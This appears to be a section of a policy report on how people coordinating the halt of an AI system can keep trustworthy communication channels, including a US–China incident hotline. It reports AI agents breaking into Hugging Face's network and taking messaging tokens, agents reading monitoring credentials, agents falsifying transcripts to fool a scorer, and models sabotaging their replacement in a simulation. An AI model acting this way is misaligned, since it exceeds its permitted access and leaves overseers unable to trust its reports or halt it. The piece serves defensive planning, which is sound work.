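Some ways of halting an AI can also cut the coordinators' own channels. A cloud operator that cannot isolate one model might disconnect a whole data centre, along with any communication services that depend on it. In October 2025, a fault in a single AWS region disrupted Slack, Zoom and Signal at the same time. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND examined a more extreme option in 2025, a worldwide internet shutdown to fight an AI system that had escaped human control. Such a shutdown would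 cut most of the coordinators' channels.

This takes fairly little preparation. Before giving the order, the coordinator should know which of the team's tools run on the model. The coordinator should also send out a phone number for confirmations, because the chat routine that normally collects them may stop along with the model. Investigators need a second model, either from another supplier or running on their own machines, and a few people who can read logs without a model's help.

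Halting any widely used model would probably disable some tools. It would be much less likely to cut off all contact, unless the halt also affected the data centres or networks that carry ordinary messages.

### When the system can read or alter the messages

During the July attack, agents obtained tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. A token is a string of characters that software presents in place of a password. According to OpenAI's timeline, by the afternoon of 12 July they held every type of token the platform used. That night they connected a machine they controlled to Hugging Face's private network.

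Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. If its staff discussed the intrusion on that platform before then, the agents may have been able to read the discussion. But having the tokens doesn't prove that the agents read responders' messages, let alone forged any.

On 19 July, less than three hours after the monitoring tool's alert, agents in a test at OpenAI read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a protected store, including credentials for the tool's sensors. If those credentials allowed changes, an agent could interfere with the report that something is wrong, which is the first message a halt needs. Staff might then take the lack of a report to mean that all was well.

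Wijk and colleagues found that some agents also learned to falsify records of their own actions and could make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries. The false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automatic scorer, not people.

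A person halting a system could face a similar problem. If the system controls the machine that reports its status, a "stopped" message is weak evidence that it has stopped. The cloud operator could use meters that the system cannot reach to check for a drop in the machines' power use or network traffic, then phone in the result.

After some agents impersonated others on the message board, the agents developed a way to sign messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. Models available in 2026 can therefore forge messages in a shared channel and recognise forgery as a problem worth solving.

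There is much less evidence that a system would use these abilities to prevent its own halt. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' credentials, some of those still running noticed. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, one decided to wait, another took the failure for an overloaded server, and a third told the board that a token no longer worked. They were trying to pass a test, and this looks nothing like resisting shutdown. In Anthropic's simulated company, some models did sabotage people's plans to replace them, but the setting was highly artificial.

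But a system can be a danger to the coordinators even if it has no goal of avoiding shutdown. An agent that tampers with records to get a better score could accidentally mislead the people halting it, because they would be reading the same records.

The team therefore has to treat its channel as compromised. That means using separate accounts and devices, not announcing the move in the old chat, and confirming orders with code words or call-backs. The team should also keep its messages and evidence away from the suspected model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. A different model, or a person, could check a sample of its conclusions.

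The team would not have long to make the switch. Inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Rogers took nearly five hours to send out its emergency SIM cards in 2022, which would have used up more than a third of that time.

This situation is less likely than a halt in which ordinary channels suffice, but the July incident makes it plausible. The incident also shows that one halt can put two recipients in different situations, so a coordinator can't declare one channel safe for everyone. Hugging Face had reason to distrust its chat for part of that weekend, but nothing OpenAI has described shows agents inside its staff's email or chat.

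### Telling another government

AI agents can break into a computer abroad as easily as one at home, so a foreign government may be among the first to need a warning. After the Hugging Face attack, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A notice to another country can be late because investigators haven't found the breach, lawyers are reviewing the wording, nobody knows whom to call, or the channel has failed. The date of the notice can't show which of these caused the delay.

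The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. It also quotes China's State Council, which used almost the same words but wrote "AI". The two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November.

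Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes the hotline negotiators had in mind before the summit. Each country could use it to warn the other about a rogue AI operating anywhere in the world, or to explain that an autonomous system had done something that might look like an attack. Such an explanation could prevent a war, but only if the recipient believed it. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could claim that an AI system had acted alone. Code words would prove which government had sent the message, but not that it was true.

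By mid-November, much of the arrangement was still undecided, at least in public. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected a presidential meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the talks. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

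Specialists interviewed by VOA described some of the work left. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He also expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff. He suggested unauthorised access by an AI agent as a likely trigger. The Hugging Face attack would have met that criterion if it had crossed the border. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack might not have met that threshold.

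The announced channel is for alerts, and neither government has promised to halt anything in response to one. To use it for a joint halt, an American developer would have to tell the US government, which would tell the Chinese government, which would tell a Chinese developer. If each link took half an hour, the request would take 90 minutes to arrive and the confirmation another 90 to return. The American developer would have to decide whether to stop its own model during those three hours or keep it running until it had proof that its competitor had stopped.

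The channel also needs someone at the other end who will answer. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the line was available. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is a model, since its operators exchanged test messages every hour.

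The three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit whose CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. CATALINK addresses the equipment, while Triolo's point about domestic reporting concerns an earlier step, because a government can't pass on an incident that its own companies haven't reported to it.

### Is a separate channel worth the trouble?

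Email and telephones don't need AI, which is a good reason to doubt that halting a model would cut off the people coordinating the halt. The outages of 2026 largely support this, as does the July incident, in which the two companies contacted each other within a day or so of Hugging Face's announcement. But a chat service that works without AI is less of a safeguard if an AI system has obtained the tokens for it, because the system can then read the messages.

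Halting one model leaves others running. Hugging Face switched models partway through its investigation and carried on. But a second supplier can fail on the same morning as the first, as happened in September 2026, and a halt of all the most capable models would deliberately remove the alternatives.

Open-weight models would survive such a halt more easily because people run copies on their own machines. Responders could keep using those copies, but they would also make the halt harder to carry out. If the dangerous system were open-weight, the coordinator could not draw up a complete list of people to call, and a better communication channel would not solve that problem.

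The most serious objection is that a slow, unfamiliar channel could delay the halt or carry a false order. The equipment would probably cause only a short delay. An identity check that adds two minutes to a call would have added little to the five and a half hours OpenAI took on 19 July. The delay could be much longer if staff had never used the channel and had to look for the phones, which is a reason to practice using it.

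False orders are harder to deal with because an attacker can use a halt to do harm. An attacker who persuaded Hugging Face to switch off its AI tools would have disabled the system that helped detect the July intrusion. Anyone who receives an unverified order has to weigh the harm of delaying a real halt against the harm of obeying a forged order.

Suppose it takes ten minutes to check whether a halt order is genuine. For an internal test, waiting might do $1 million of damage if the order is genuine, while stopping the system during the check might cost $20,000 if the order is forged. Stopping first is then cheaper on average if the chance that the order is genuine is above about 2% (20,000 ÷ 1,020,000). If a false stop instead cost $5 million, as it might for a model that hospitals use, the threshold would rise to about 83%. The staff of a test laboratory could therefore stop on almost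 any plausible call and check afterwards, but the operator of a hospital service should usually check first.

An order to restart needs the stricter rule in both places. Leaving a test off for another ten minutes does little harm, while a forged all-clear could undo the whole halt. The delay matters more for a hospital service, but staff will already be working without the model and can usually continue until someone has called back.

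These thresholds are based on invented costs. The large cyber exercises offer little to replace those costs with, because none of their main findings concerns people who have to halt an AI system they are using themselves. OpenAI's July shutdown was a real halt, but hardly anyone depended on the model.
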